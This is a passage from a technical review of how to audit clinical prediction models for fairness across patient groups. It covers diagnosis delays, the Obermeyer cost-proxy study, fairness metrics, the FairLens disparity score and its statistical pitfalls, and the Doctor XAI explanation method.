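Some groups wait longer than others for a diagnosis. *Dementia Diagnosis Disparities by Race and Ethnicity* (Lin, Daly and colleagues, 2021) linked a national survey of older Americans, which tests memory and thinking, to Medicare and Medicaid claims, and checked whether people with probable dementia had received a diagnosis code on time. The diagnosis was late or missing for 41% of White, 46% of Black and 54% of Hispanic participants. The average delay was 31 months for White, 35 for Black and 44 for Hispanic participants.

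Such delays can make a model look better for the group that waits longest. Suppose a model raises its alert at the same stage of dementia in everyone. Because Hispanic patients receive their dementia code about a year later than White patients, more of their alerts would count as on time in RAVEN's on-time ratio, even though the alerts came no earlier in the disease.

Gao and colleagues required a one-year gap between the prediction and the diagnosis, but this has a similar weakness. The gap removes most of the cases that doctors are already investigating in a group with prompt diagnosis, while in a group with slow diagnosis it leaves in many people who have been ill for years, whose diagnoses are easier to predict.

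### A model that matches unequal records

An invented example illustrates the effect on an audit. Groups A and B each have 10,000 patients, 1,000 of whom have the same disease. In each group, 2,000 patients have a history that puts them at high risk, and 800 of these are ill. The other 200 cases are among the 8,000 low-risk patients. The hospital records the disease in 80% of ill patients in group A and 50% in group B. A model learns the recorded rates exactly.

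| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who are ill | 10% | 10% |
| Patients with the code | 8% | 5% |
| Average predicted probability | 8% | 5% |
| Predicted probability, high-risk patients | 32% | 20% |
| Share of high-risk patients who are ill | 40% | 40% |
| Calibration error against the records | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC against the records | 0.83 | 0.82 |

The model's calibration and AUROC are almost equally good for both groups. But it predicts only half the true risk for group B, compared with four-fifths for group A. A nurse who calls everyone with a predicted probability above 25% will call all 2,000 high-risk patients in group A and none in group B. An auditor who compared the calls would notice the difference, but it would seem justified because the disease appears less common in group B's records.

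In this example the model can tell the groups apart, either because it receives the attribute or because the attribute can be inferred from the histories. If it could not, it would give all high-risk patients a probability of 26%, and the nurse would call high-risk patients from both groups. The average prediction would be 6.5% in each group, which is too low for group A and too high for group B compared with the recorded rates of 8% and 5%. An auditor who took the codes as the truth would report that the model overestimates illness in group B. Correcting for this would lower the scores of patients whose illness the hospital already misses.

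The example assumes that the hospital misses cases at random within each group and never records the disease in a healthy patient. Neither assumption is quite true in practice, and an auditor who sees only codes cannot tell how far off they are.

### The Obermeyer study

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial risk score that a large academic hospital used to choose patients for a programme of extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, US health systems applied tools of this type to about 200 million people a year. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score were automatically considered for the programme, and primary care doctors were prompted to consider those above the 55th.

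The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients between 2013 and 2015, grouped by self-reported race. The software calculated the score from insurance claims, using age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and past costs, but not race. The researchers had the scores, the inputs and the patients' later health, and they knew what outcome the developer had trained the model to predict.

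The researchers compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26%. Laboratory values and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had worse hypertension, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia than White patients with the same score. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%.

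The developer had trained the model to predict the cost of care in the coming year, and for that purpose it was nearly unbiased. In the top 5% of scores, the average cost was $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this gap to barriers such as poverty, transport and work, and to differences in how doctors treat Black patients and how much patients trust doctors. The model correctly predicted that the health system would spend less on Black patients, but the hospital used its predictions as a measure of need.

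The researchers tested this explanation by training three new models on the same inputs, without race, each with a different target. The table describes the patients each model ranked at or above the 97th percentile. "Avoidable cost" means spending on emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target of the model | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among those selected |
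|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, who still accounted for a large part of total spending. The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new version that predicted a combination of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

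This is strong evidence for the general mechanism. An audit that used cost as the outcome would have passed the model, and only a different measure of health revealed the fault. The count of chronic conditions comes from diagnosis codes, so if doctors underdiagnose Black patients, the true gap was larger. The laboratory values are therefore an important check.

Next-visit models predict codes, which measure health more directly than costs do. But a patient who cannot get to a clinic generates neither a cost nor a code, so the predictions will still have some of the same bias. The amount depends on the disease and the hospital, and an auditor cannot estimate it from the Obermeyer results.

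### Better outcomes to audit against

The most practical check is to define diseases by more than codes. A blood sugar test can confirm diabetes, and poor kidney function on two tests at least three months apart can confirm chronic kidney disease. Prescriptions also help, and Gao and colleagues already count some drugs as evidence of the diseases in their evaluation. A patient with repeated abnormal kidney tests but no code then counts as a missed case, and the auditor can compare how often this happens in each group.

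These checks work only for patients who had the test or the prescription, so a group with less access to care is again at a disadvantage. A prescription can also suggest the wrong diagnosis. Doctors prescribe metformin, for example, for polycystic ovary syndrome as well as diabetes. Instruments can also be less accurate for one group. In *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues (2020) compared the fingertip sensors that estimate blood oxygen with direct blood measurements. Among patients whose sensor read 92% to 96%, 11.7% of Black patients had dangerously low blood oxygen, compared with 3.6% of White patients. An auditor who used the sensor to confirm respiratory failure would miss more cases in Black patients.

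Chart review is slower but can find cases that were never coded. Reviewers should not know the model's prediction or, where possible, the patient's group. Starting with patients who have a high score and no code is efficient because missed cases concentrate among them. In the invented example, 100 such charts from group A would contain about 12 ill patients, and 100 from group B about 25. This difference is just large enough to show that the hospital misses more cases in group B. The group B rate also implies about 400 missed cases among all 1,600 such patients in that group. Reviewers can find only what clinicians wrote down, so chart review still misses people who never came in.

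The auditor can also choose an outcome that depends less on who gets a diagnosis. Deaths are a good candidate because registries record them regardless of insurance, but they do not show which disease the model missed, and they depend on treatment. Emergency admissions are more directly related to the disease, but uninsured patients may use emergency departments for problems that others take to a family doctor. Research cohorts that give everyone the same test, as the dementia survey did, avoid unequal testing. They are too small and selective to represent a hospital's patients, but they can show roughly how unequally a disease is recorded.

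With such an estimate, the auditor can correct the recorded rates:

true rate = recorded rate / share of cases that the hospital records

This again assumes that nobody has the code without the disease. Group B's recorded rate is 5%, so its true rate would be 6.25% if the hospital recorded 80% of cases and 10% if it recorded half. The auditor can repeat the comparison between groups at both ends of the plausible range. If the model looks fair at one end but not the other, codes alone cannot show whether it is fair, and the hospital should review charts before buying it.

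## Comparing performance across patient groups

An auditor who can query a model and has usable group labels and outcomes still has to compare the groups. Researchers designed most fairness measures for one yes-or-no outcome and two groups. But a next-visit model predicts hundreds of codes, and combining age, sex, ethnicity and insurance divides a hospital's patients into hundreds of overlapping groups.

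### Fairness measures for a single outcome

Suppose a model flags every patient whose predicted risk of heart failure exceeds a threshold. Each common measure requires a different quantity to be equal in both patient groups.

| Measure | What must be equal |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all patients that the model flags |
| Equal opportunity | Share of ill patients that it flags (sensitivity) |
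| Equalised odds | Sensitivity, and also the share of healthy patients that it flags (false positive rate) |
| Predictive parity | Share of flagged patients who are ill |
| Calibration within groups | Share of patients with a given score who are ill, which should also match the score |

A model can rarely satisfy all the fairness criteria at once. Take two invented groups of 1,000 patients, with 200 ill patients in group A and 100 in group B. The model flags 75% of the ill and 10% of the healthy in both groups, so it satisfies equalised odds. In group A it flags 150 ill and 80 healthy patients, so 65% of its alerts are correct. In group B it flags 75 ill and 90 healthy patients, so only 45% are correct. The share of patients flagged also differs, at 23% in group A and 16.5% in group B.

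The conflict arises because the disease is twice as common in group A. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can generally combine calibration within groups with equal error rates only if the outcome is equally common in the groups or the predictions are perfect. A hospital therefore has to choose a measure based on what an alert leads to. If a nurse telephones the patient, a missed case is the worse error and equal sensitivity matters most. If the alert leads to an invasive test, false positives matter more. *What is Fair?* (2024), a review of fairness definitions in health, calls the use of these definitions in clinical settings an open problem.

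Demographic parity is the fairness criterion least suited to diagnosis. *Monitoring fairness in machine learning models that predict patient mortality* (van Schaik, Liu and colleagues, 2021) audited a model that estimates the risk of death in intensive care. At a threshold of 5% risk, the model flagged 86% of patients admitted after a cardiac arrest and 1% of those with diabetic ketoacidosis. Cardiac arrest is far more deadly, so a large gap is expected. Similarly, a next-visit model could satisfy demographic parity for pregnancy codes only by predicting them as often for men as for women.

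With many codes and many groups, these measures also produce too many numbers to read. CCS has 285 categories, and the FairLens audit covered 340 groups, so computing one measure for every combination gives 96,900 results. If each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 4,800 would look unfair even if the model were perfectly fair. Most combinations also contain very few cases. Modenesi and colleagues test a yes-or-no outcome in a group only if they expect at least ten cases there. In a group of 286 visits, a category would have to occur in at least 3.5% of visits to meet that threshold.

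### Equal AUROC with unequal error rates

Auditors often compare AUROC between groups, and it can be computed without choosing a threshold. However, two groups can have the same AUROC while patients in one receive far more false alarms at a given threshold. In the earlier AUROC example, two ill patients had scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and four healthy ones had 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If these patients are group A, and group B has the same patients with every score halved, the AUROC is 0.875 in both groups because halving does not change the order. At a threshold of 0.35, the model flags both ill patients and one of the four healthy ones in group A, but only one ill patient and no healthy ones in group B.

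Real models show the same pattern. In the mortality audit, the AUROC was 0.928 for both Black and Hispanic patients, but at the 5% threshold the model wrongly flagged 17.5% of Black survivors and 14.6% of Hispanic survivors. It also correctly flagged 87.5% of the Black patients who died, compared with 84.9% of the Hispanic patients who died, so it is unclear from these figures which group is worse off. Van Schaik and colleagues give no group sizes or margins of error, so some of the three-point gap among survivors may be due to chance.

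Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on chest X-rays in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*. They built 117 models, one for each combination of 13 findings and nine image-processing networks. Each model used one threshold for all patients, set to catch 80% of positive images in separate validation data. The researchers measured the performance gap between the best and worst of up to four race groups within each of two hospitals.

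| Within one hospital | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant race gap in AUROC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Median AUROC gap (gap expected by chance) | 0.060 (0.046) | 0.034 (0.033) |
| Models with a significant race gap in false positive rate | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median gap in false positive rate (gap expected by chance) | 0.118 (0.038) | 0.059 (0.029) |

In the median MIMIC-CXR model, the worst-off race group had 12 more false positives per 100 X-rays without the finding than the best-off group. The row of zeros for AUROC is weaker evidence of equal performance than it appears, because a typical gap in MIMIC-CXR had to exceed about 0.08 to count as significant, even before correction for the number of models. The groups may therefore still differ in AUROC by several hundredths.

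Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that developers and hospitals examine the threshold for each group before retraining a model. In the invented example, a threshold of 0.175 for group B would give that group the same error rates as group A. Real scores seldom differ by such a simple factor. In the X-ray models, the group with the fewest false positives also tended to have the lowest sensitivity, so lowering its threshold would catch more disease but cause more false positives. The study did not test group thresholds.

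Group thresholds also have practical drawbacks. The hospital must know each patient's group, which is often missing from the record. Two people with identical histories could get different predictions, which the hospital would have to justify to patients and probably to its lawyers. A next-visit model with 285 categories and five ethnic groups would need 1,425 thresholds, many of them based on only a few cases.

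Training on more data from a group addresses a different problem. It can help if the model ranks that group's patients poorly because it was trained on too few of them. Lotfinia and colleagues also trained networks on a race-balanced set with 5,576 images from each of five categories, about 15% of the available training images. These networks still had race gaps in the false positive rate but no significant gaps in AUROC.

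### How FairLens forms and scores groups

Panigutti and colleagues designed FairLens for models that return a whole list of diagnoses, so that an auditor gets one number per group instead of hundreds. The software first stratifies the visits, or sorts them into groups. The first version of the audit used two sexes, three types of insurance, five ethnic groups and five age bands. Each attribute can also be "any", which gives 3 × 4 × 6 × 6 = 432 possible groups. A visit by a white woman over 65 on Medicare belongs to 16 of them, from "white women over 65 on Medicare" to "everyone".

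For each group, the software then compares two mixes of codes. One is the share that each CCS category has among the diagnoses the hospital recorded, and the other is its share among the diagnoses the model predicted. The disparity score is the Wasserstein distance between the two, which is the least work needed to turn one mix into the other:

W(P, Q) = min Σ T(a, b) × d(a, b)

Here P is the recorded mix, Q is the predicted mix, T(a, b) is the share moved from category a to category b, and d(a, b) is the distance between the two categories. The minimum is over all ways of moving shares that turn P into Q.

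The result depends heavily on the distance d, and the paper's main text does not state which distance the software uses. One option is to treat all categories as equally far apart. Another is to use the CCS numbers as positions on a line, which is easy to program but medically arbitrary. The table shows the result under each option for a model that overestimates the share of essential hypertension (category 98) by 10 percentage points and underestimates the share of one other category by 10 points.

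| Category with too low a share | Score, all distances equal to 1 | Score, category numbers as positions |
|---|---|---|
| 99, hypertension with complications | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 106, irregular heartbeat | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2621, place where an injury occurred | 0.1 | 252.3 |

If the distance used category numbers as positions, injury codes would dominate the ranking simply because their numbers are above 2,600. Two groups of older women with high scores in the 2021 audit had too few predicted codes for falls and places of injury, so the numbering alone would make their scores high. A distance based on the CCS hierarchy would make more medical sense, because confusing two kinds of hypertension would count as a smaller error than confusing hypertension with a fall. Panigutti and colleagues published their code, and an auditor should check which distance it uses before relying on the score.

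The audit uses the model's 30 most probable categories, and Panigutti and colleagues call the result disparity@30. Admissions have about 11 codes on average, and for a visit with 11 codes, at least 19 of the 30 predictions must be wrong. If every listed category counts equally, the mix of predicted categories would differ from the recorded mix even if the model's list always included the right codes. The software then ranks the groups by their scores, scaled so that the highest is 1.

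For any group the auditor selects, the software subtracts each category's recorded share from its predicted share and lists the three largest surpluses and shortfalls. Among Asian patients over 65 (286 visits, disparity 0.88), the largest surpluses were "unclassified" at 2.3 percentage points and essential hypertension at 2.0. The shortfalls included heart valve disorders, at 0.7 points. Panigutti and colleagues singled out these disorders because they can require surgery. The model missed them in 19 patients in this group.

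Essential hypertension was also over-predicted in the two groups of older women, and Panigutti and colleagues describe this as a tendency across groups. The disparity score compares a group's predictions with its own records, not with another group's. A model that is equally poor for everyone would therefore produce high unscaled scores without any inequality. Subtracting the over-prediction for all patients from the over-prediction for a group would show how much is specific to that group.

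### Swapped predictions

A group can have a perfect disparity score even when every prediction in it is wrong. Suppose a group has two patients. At the next visit, one has heart failure and kidney disease, and the other has asthma and a broken wrist. The model predicts each patient's diagnoses for the other, so recall is zero. But each of the four diagnoses makes up a quarter of both the recorded and the predicted mix, so no code has a surplus or a shortfall, and the Wasserstein distance is zero however the distance between codes is defined.

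The same holds for groups of any size, because shuffling the predictions among a group's patients does not change the predicted mix. A program that assigned diseases at random, in proportion to how common they are in the group, would score almost perfectly. The disparity score can show that a model predicts too much hypertension for a group, but not whether it predicts hypertension for the right people. An auditor should therefore also report recall for each group. Recall alone is not enough either, because it does not show which wrong diagnoses the model adds.

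Errors can also cancel out between patients. If a model predicts too much depression for women and too little for men, the mix for both sexes together may look right. FairLens would find this because it scores women and men separately. It would not find errors that cancel out between other groups, for example patients with and without kidney disease, unless the auditor made kidney disease one of the attributes.

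### Chance results among hundreds of groups

The 2020 preprint by Panigutti and colleagues ranked all 432 groups by score alone. The top group, Black men aged 15 to 25 on Medicaid, had a score of 1.0 and a size of 16. The preprint describes a group as a set of visits in its text but as a set of patients in its formula, so the 16 may be visits by fewer than 16 men. Compared with the records, the model predicted too many mood disorders for this group (a surplus of 0.278) and too little schizophrenia (a shortfall of 0.082). The next three groups had sizes of 34, 52 and 85.

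Small groups tend to rank at the top of such a list even if a model treats everyone alike. If a diagnosis really occurs at half of all visits, its rate among 16 visits has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points, compared with 0.7 points among 5,679 visits. A few unusual patients can therefore push a small group to either end of the ranking. The preprint acknowledges that scores vary most among small groups but interprets this as a sign of possible fairness problems for rare kinds of patient.

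In the 2021 paper, Panigutti and colleagues interpret the same pattern more cautiously. They cover 340 groups, probably because they dropped those with fewer than ten visits. For each group size, they drew 1,000 random sets of that many cases from the whole audit set, ignoring age, sex, ethnicity and insurance, and calculated each set's disparity score. A group stands out only if its score is higher than nearly all the scores of random sets of the same size.

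Even in a model with no group differences, about 17 of the 340 groups would exceed the limit by chance if it is the 95th percentile of the random scores. The paper also describes the limit as the upper edge of a band that contains 95% of the random scores. If 2.5% of the scores lie above that band, eight or nine groups would be expected to exceed the limit by chance.

The paper reports the highest-scoring group in each of nine size ranges, and all nine exceed the limit. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because with about 38 independent groups in each range, the highest would exceed the 95th percentile 86% of the time by chance alone. The groups also overlap heavily. Seven of the nine consist of patients over 65, and the three largest are older men on Medicare, older men, and older people on Medicare. The audit has therefore essentially repeated one finding, that the model's mix of codes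 fits older patients poorly. That finding is fairly solid, because the largest of these groups has 5,679 visits and chance variation at that size is small.

The limits are probably too low. The largest size range extends to 24,446, but the audit set has 8,739 patients, so the sizes must count visits. Drawing visits one at a time treats them as independent, while a real group may contain dozens of visits by one person. Lotfinia and colleagues measured the effect of a similar mistake by comparing resampling whole patients with treating X-rays as independent. Resampling whole patients typically made the gap expected by chance 2.1 times as large for the false positive rate, 1.4 times for sensitivity and 1.1 times for AUROC.

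An auditor can correct for the number of groups in several ways. The strictest is to divide the 5% threshold by 340, so that a group's score must be one that would occur by chance less than once in 6,800 draws. One thousand random draws are too few to establish this. Lotfinia and colleagues instead limited the expected share of false findings among all findings to 5%, which misses fewer real differences. Modenesi and colleagues compare each group's result with the largest result that chance would produce across all groups, which accounts for overlap between groups. All three corrections make real problems in small groups harder to detect.

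The two versions of FairLens also report different results for insurance. In the preprint, the model seemed to misdiagnose Medicaid patients more often than Medicare patients. In the 2021 paper, most of the high-scoring groups are older or on Medicare, and a retrained version of the model had its highest disparity for Medicare and its lowest for Medicaid. Both versions used the same data and model design, but they divided patients differently between training and auditing.

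The X-ray study shows how much age can distort comparisons between insurance groups. Patients aged 60 or over contributed 81% of the Medicare images, 28% of the Medicaid images and 32% of the private insurance images. Within hospitals, AUROC differed significantly between insurance groups in 59 of the 117 models. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients of similar age, they found no significant differences, although the smaller groups made the test less sensitive.

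### The planted-bias test

Panigutti and colleagues tested whether FairLens can find a bias they had created. They removed from the training data 90% of the patients with "Other" insurance, a category that included 47% of the audit patients in the preprint. They trained one copy of Doctor AI on the remaining data and, as a baseline, another on a random sample of the same size with the original mix of patients. They then audited both copies on the same test patients.

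| | Baseline model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Recall@10 | 0.454 | 0.449 |
| Recall@20 | 0.591 | 0.586 |
| Recall@30 | 0.683 | 0.671 |
| Mean rank of groups with "Other" insurance | 111 | 94 |
| Mean rank of groups with Medicare | 108 | 119 |
| Mean rank of groups with Medicaid | 144 | 155 |

A lower rank means a higher disparity score. Groups with "Other" insurance moved from second to first place among the three types, as expected if the score works. Recall and AUROC within each insurance type stayed almost constant or fell slightly, while the disparity score of the "Other" patients rose clearly when calculated on the 20 or 30 most probable codes. Panigutti and colleagues conclude that their score detects a bias that the standard measures do not detect.

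Another reading is that the bias did little harm. Training on a smaller but balanced sample lowered recall@30 from 0.712 to 0.683, and skewing the sample lowered it by a smaller amount, to 0.671. The model lost nine-tenths of a group's training patients but still found nearly as many of that group's diagnoses, so it may have learned most of what it needed from the other patients. If so, the disparity score would be more sensitive than recall, but to a change of little clinical importance. The paper does not examine whether the changed predictions would affect anyone's care.

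Removing the patients also took almost all children under 15 out of the training data, and children topped the ranking of the biased model. The group with the highest score was ten visits by white girls under 15 with "Other" insurance. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of missing insurance groups from that of missing children, whose diagnoses differ far more from everyone else's.

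The test therefore shows that the score responds to a severe shortage of training data for a large group. It was a single experiment with one type of bias, and the paper gives no margins of error for the change in ranks. Repeating it with several random seeds, and with 10%, 30% and 50% of the patients removed, would show how small a shortage the score can detect. The experiment also does not show how the score responds to biased records, since all the patients came from one hospital.

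### Searching for errors within groups

FairLens requires the auditor to name the attributes in advance. Other methods search the data for sets of patients with large errors, but this search can create false findings. Ovalle, Dev and colleagues (*Auditing Algorithmic Fairness in Machine Learning for Health with Severity-based LOGAN*, 2022) audited a model that predicted death in hospital from clinical notes in MIMIC-III. The model was correct for 75.0% of patients with diabetes and 84.1% of those without. Their method, SLOGAN, grouped patients with similar notes and severity of illness into clusters, while making the accuracy gap between patients with and without diabetes as large as possible within clusters. In the worst cluster, the model was correct for 54.5% of patients with diabetes and 91.7% of the others, a gap of 37 percentage points.

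The test set had only 309 patients. The percentages in the worst cluster would fit 6 correct predictions out of 11 for one group and 11 out of 12 for the other. If those counts are right, the gap has a margin of error of about 33 points, and that doesn't account for the method having searched for the largest gap. The cluster had more patients with other chronic illnesses and fewer English speakers than the rest, and Ovalle and colleagues note that this matches known health disparities. The gap may be a real problem, but a hospital would need to confirm it on new patients.

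Modenesi and colleagues train a random forest to predict the outcome on one part of the data. They consider two patients similar if many of the forest's trees sort them into the same final branch, and they group similar patients into "pockets". They form a second set of pockets from a simple regression to catch errors that follow one strong predictor. Race, sex and the audited model's errors don't influence how the pockets form. On separate patients, they then measure the average of predicted minus observed outcomes in each pocket, and how much this error differs between patient groups within the pocket.

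They applied it to synthetic data from the Obermeyer study of a care-management score, after converting the score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. The average prediction was almost exact, with 1.35 conditions predicted and 1.36 observed, but this average hid errors within groups of patients. For patients with hypertension and many earlier conditions, who made up about a third of all patients, the prediction was 0.78 conditions too low. For the four healthier groups, it was between 0.19 and 0.72 too high.

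The score underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.65 more than White patients'. This is partly because 49% of Black patients and 33% of White patients were in the hypertension pocket, where the score was too low for both. By a rough calculation from these figures, this accounts for about 0.2 of the 0.65. Most of the rest is a gap between Black and White patients in the same pocket, which was 0.61 in the hypertension pocket. Correcting the score for that pocket as a whole would remove the 0.2 but not the gap within the pocket. A model trained to predict illness instead of cost had no significant gap in any pocket, though a small overall gap of 0.13 remained.

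The second audit examined APACHE IVa, a widely used score that estimates intensive care patients' risk of death. It used data from hospitals that were not used to form the pockets. The last column of the table shows what would happen if a hospital applied the simplest correction, multiplying every prediction by 8.1/11.0 so that the overall average is right.

| Patients | Predicted deaths | Observed deaths | Predicted after simple correction |
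|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11.0% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| Low-risk pocket (half of the stays) | 5.4% | 2.4% | 4.0% |
| Moderate-risk pocket | 5.7% | 5.4% | 4.2% |
| Mostly ventilated patients | 21.2% | 16.9% | 15.6% |

The correction leaves the low-risk predictions too high and makes the moderate-risk predictions, which were nearly right, too low. Recalibrating each pocket separately would avoid this, but estimating each correction requires enough deaths in the pocket, and checking it requires new patients. The error among ventilated patients is also uncertain, since it would not be significant at the stricter threshold that the researchers' simulations suggest for patients grouped by hospital.

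The audit provided much less evidence about ethnic groups. Only two pockets had enough patients to compare Black and White patients, and neither showed a significant gap. The method could not compare Hispanic and White patients because the Hispanic patients were too unevenly spread across hospitals, as if they had all come from about four hospitals of equal size. For a newly trained model, the overall gap between Black and White patients was 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.1 to 3.8. That interval includes both no gap and a gap almost half as large as the average death rate.

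In simulations, the method located planted errors for one group better than the best alternative in 15 of 17 scenarios. It did worse when an error was unrelated to the outcome, and with few, unequal hospitals it falsely reported overall errors in 9% of trials instead of the intended 5%. It also assumes that recorded outcomes are correct. The main obstacle to using it for next-visit prediction is that each set of pockets applies to only one outcome, so an auditor would have to choose perhaps ten important diseases or build 285 sets.

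### Published results by group

The review by Hama and colleagues found that published comparisons are still rare. In the mortality audit, AUROC varied little by sex (0.922 to 0.925) or race (0.922 to 0.934), but it varied much more by diagnosis, from 0.817 for cardiac arrest to 0.963 for diabetic ketoacidosis. An audit by race and sex alone would have missed the patients for whom the model is least reliable.

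The largest unfairness that van Schaik and colleagues found depended on where a patient was treated. Intensive care staff rate consciousness on the Glasgow Coma Scale, from 3 (completely unresponsive) to 15. Some units record a 3 for sedated patients who can't be assessed, so a model treats them as comatose. In the units that recorded a 3 most often, an older model wrongly flagged 35.6% of survivors, compared with 15.4% in the units that did so least. A new model designed to be robust to this practice reduced the rates to 17.8% and 9.8%. Shmatko and colleagues' Delphi-2M has a similar weakness. It predicts much higher rates of some diseases for people whose earlier diagnoses came from hospital records. In both cases, the groups result from how institutions collected the data and would not appear in a list of protected attributes.

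Some published comparisons do not match clinical conditions. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) predicted type 2 diabetes from clinical notes and reported that its model was generally fairer across groups than language models. The study matched each test patient with diabetes to one without it of similar age, sex and race, so about half of every group had diabetes. Equal prevalence is the special case in which a model can satisfy several fairness measures at once. In a clinic, where diabetes is more common in some groups than in others, the share of the model's alerts that are correct could differ considerably between groups. The test sets were also small, with 712 and 291 patients.

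A reliable comparison between patient groups needs many cases of the disease in each group. Suppose a model finds 60% of heart failure cases in one group and 50% in another. An auditor needs about 385 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this gap. If heart failure is coded at 2% of visits, that requires more than 19,000 visits per group. The FairLens audit had 657 visits by Asian patients, which would include about 13 cases at that rate.

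Pooling data from several hospitals or years gives larger groups but can create false differences between them. In the X-ray study, all 552 Hispanic test patients came from one of the two hospitals and most of the Asian patients came from the other. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled the hospitals, 40 of the 117 models had a significant race gap in AUROC, but none did within either hospital. They therefore also calculated the gap within each hospital and averaged the results, which hospitals could do together without exchanging patient records.

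## Explaining a group's errors from the model's answers

FairLens flagged Asian patients over 65 as a group for which Doctor AI predicted too few heart valve disorders. A hospital can investigate why, even if the model is closed, by altering a patient's history, querying the model again and seeing which changes affect the prediction. Doctor XAI, the explanation method that FairLens uses, automates this and summarises the results as a rule.

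### How Doctor XAI arrives at a rule

Doctor XAI builds a small decision tree that imitates the model only for patients similar to one chosen patient. The idea comes from LIME (2016), a widely used method that approximates a complex model with a simple one near a single case. Panigutti and colleagues adapted it to sequences of visits, lists of predicted diagnoses, and codes arranged in a hierarchy.

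The software starts by finding real patients with similar histories. Multi-hot vectors do not show which conditions are alike, so Doctor XAI uses the ICD-9 tree instead. It compares two codes c₁ and c₂ with the Wu-Palmer formula:

similarity = 2 d(L, R) / (d(c₁, L) + d(c₂, L) + 2 d(L, R))

Here R is the root of the tree, L is the lowest entry that contains both codes, and d counts the steps between two entries. In a simplified tree of chapters, blocks and three-digit categories, a broken hand and a broken wrist share a block two steps below the root, and each is one step below that block. Their similarity is 4/(1 + 1 + 4), or 0.67. Food poisoning and a broken wrist share only the root, so their similarity is 0.

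To compare two visits, the software finds the edits with the smallest total weight that turn one list of codes into the other. Adding or removing a code has a weight of 1, and replacing one has a weight of 1 minus the similarity of the two codes, so replacing the broken hand with the broken wrist has a weight of 0.33. This weighted edit distance depends on the order of the codes, so the software must at least list them consistently. It then compares whole histories with dynamic time warping, which can match one visit to several consecutive visits of the other patient. A patient with two visits can therefore be close to one who had the same illnesses over four. The software keeps the k closest patients, for example ten.

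Ten patients are too few to train a tree, so Doctor XAI creates synthetic ones by deleting codes from the real ones. It picks a code at random from a patient's history and deletes every code there in the same three-digit category. In an example from Panigutti and colleagues, a patient has seven different codes in categories 276 (fluid and acid-base disorders), 507 (lung inflammation from inhaled material) and 530 (diseases of the oesophagus). If the software picks 276.4, it also deletes 276.1 and 276.2, so the synthetic patient has no fluid or acid-base disorder at any visit. Deleting whole categories allows 2³ = 8 versions of this patient, each with a different set of conditions. Deleting codes independently would allow 2⁷ = 128, but many would differ only in which variant of a condition remains.

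The software alters the neighbours' histories rather than the chosen patient's. Small changes to a single history might never change the prediction, and a decision tree can't learn anything if every example has the same prediction.

The software then queries the black box for each synthetic patient and trains the tree on the answers. The tree needs one number per code, so Doctor XAI turns each code's timing into a score. A code gets 0.5 for appearing at the last visit, 0.25 for the one before, 0.125 for the one before that, and so on. The table shows the scores for the three-visit patient from the earlier encoding example.

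| Code | Visit 1 (0.125) | Visit 2 (0.25) | Visit 3 (0.5) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 433.10, narrowed carotid artery | yes | no | no | 0.125 |
| 453.81, clot in an arm vein | yes | yes | yes | 0.875 |
| 788.5, very low urine output | no | no | yes | 0.5 |
| 790.01, sudden drop in red cells | no | no | yes | 0.5 |

Each pattern of visits has its own score, as in a binary number. A code from the last visit always scores at least 0.5, and a code missing from that visit always scores below 0.5.

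To explain a prediction, the software follows the chosen patient's path through the tree and lists the tree's conditions along it. One patient in the paper had four visits, with a code for acute kidney failure (584.5) only at the second-to-last. This gives the code a score of 0.25, and the tree's threshold for it was 0.12. Panigutti and colleagues round the threshold to 0.125, the score for a code that appears only at the third-to-last visit, and interpret this condition on the score as "at least once in the last three visits".

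### How closely the tree imitates the model

Panigutti and colleagues tested Doctor XAI on 1,000 MIMIC-III patients, explaining the ten categories that Doctor AI ranked highest for each patient. They measured fidelity, the agreement between the tree and the model on synthetic patients that the tree had not trained on. The table gives it as an F1 score, where 1 means the tree and the model always agree. In the versions without hierarchical deletion, the software drew each code's score at random from a normal distribution fitted to the neighbours.

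| Use of the ICD-9 hierarchy | 10 neighbours | 30 neighbours | 50 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| To find neighbours and to delete codes | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Only to find neighbours | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Not at all | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.78 |

The benefit came from deleting whole categories. With 10 or 50 neighbours, using the hierarchy only to find neighbours was worse than not using it at all, and with 50 the full method was barely ahead.

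Part of the advantage may come from an easier test. Fidelity is measured on synthetic patients, which each version creates differently. If the software deletes one category at a time, a neighbour with codes in 20 categories yields only 20 different synthetic patients, and ten such neighbours yield 200. A larger synthetic set would contain duplicates, so the same patients could appear in both the tree's training and test sets. A fairer comparison would test all three versions on the same patients.

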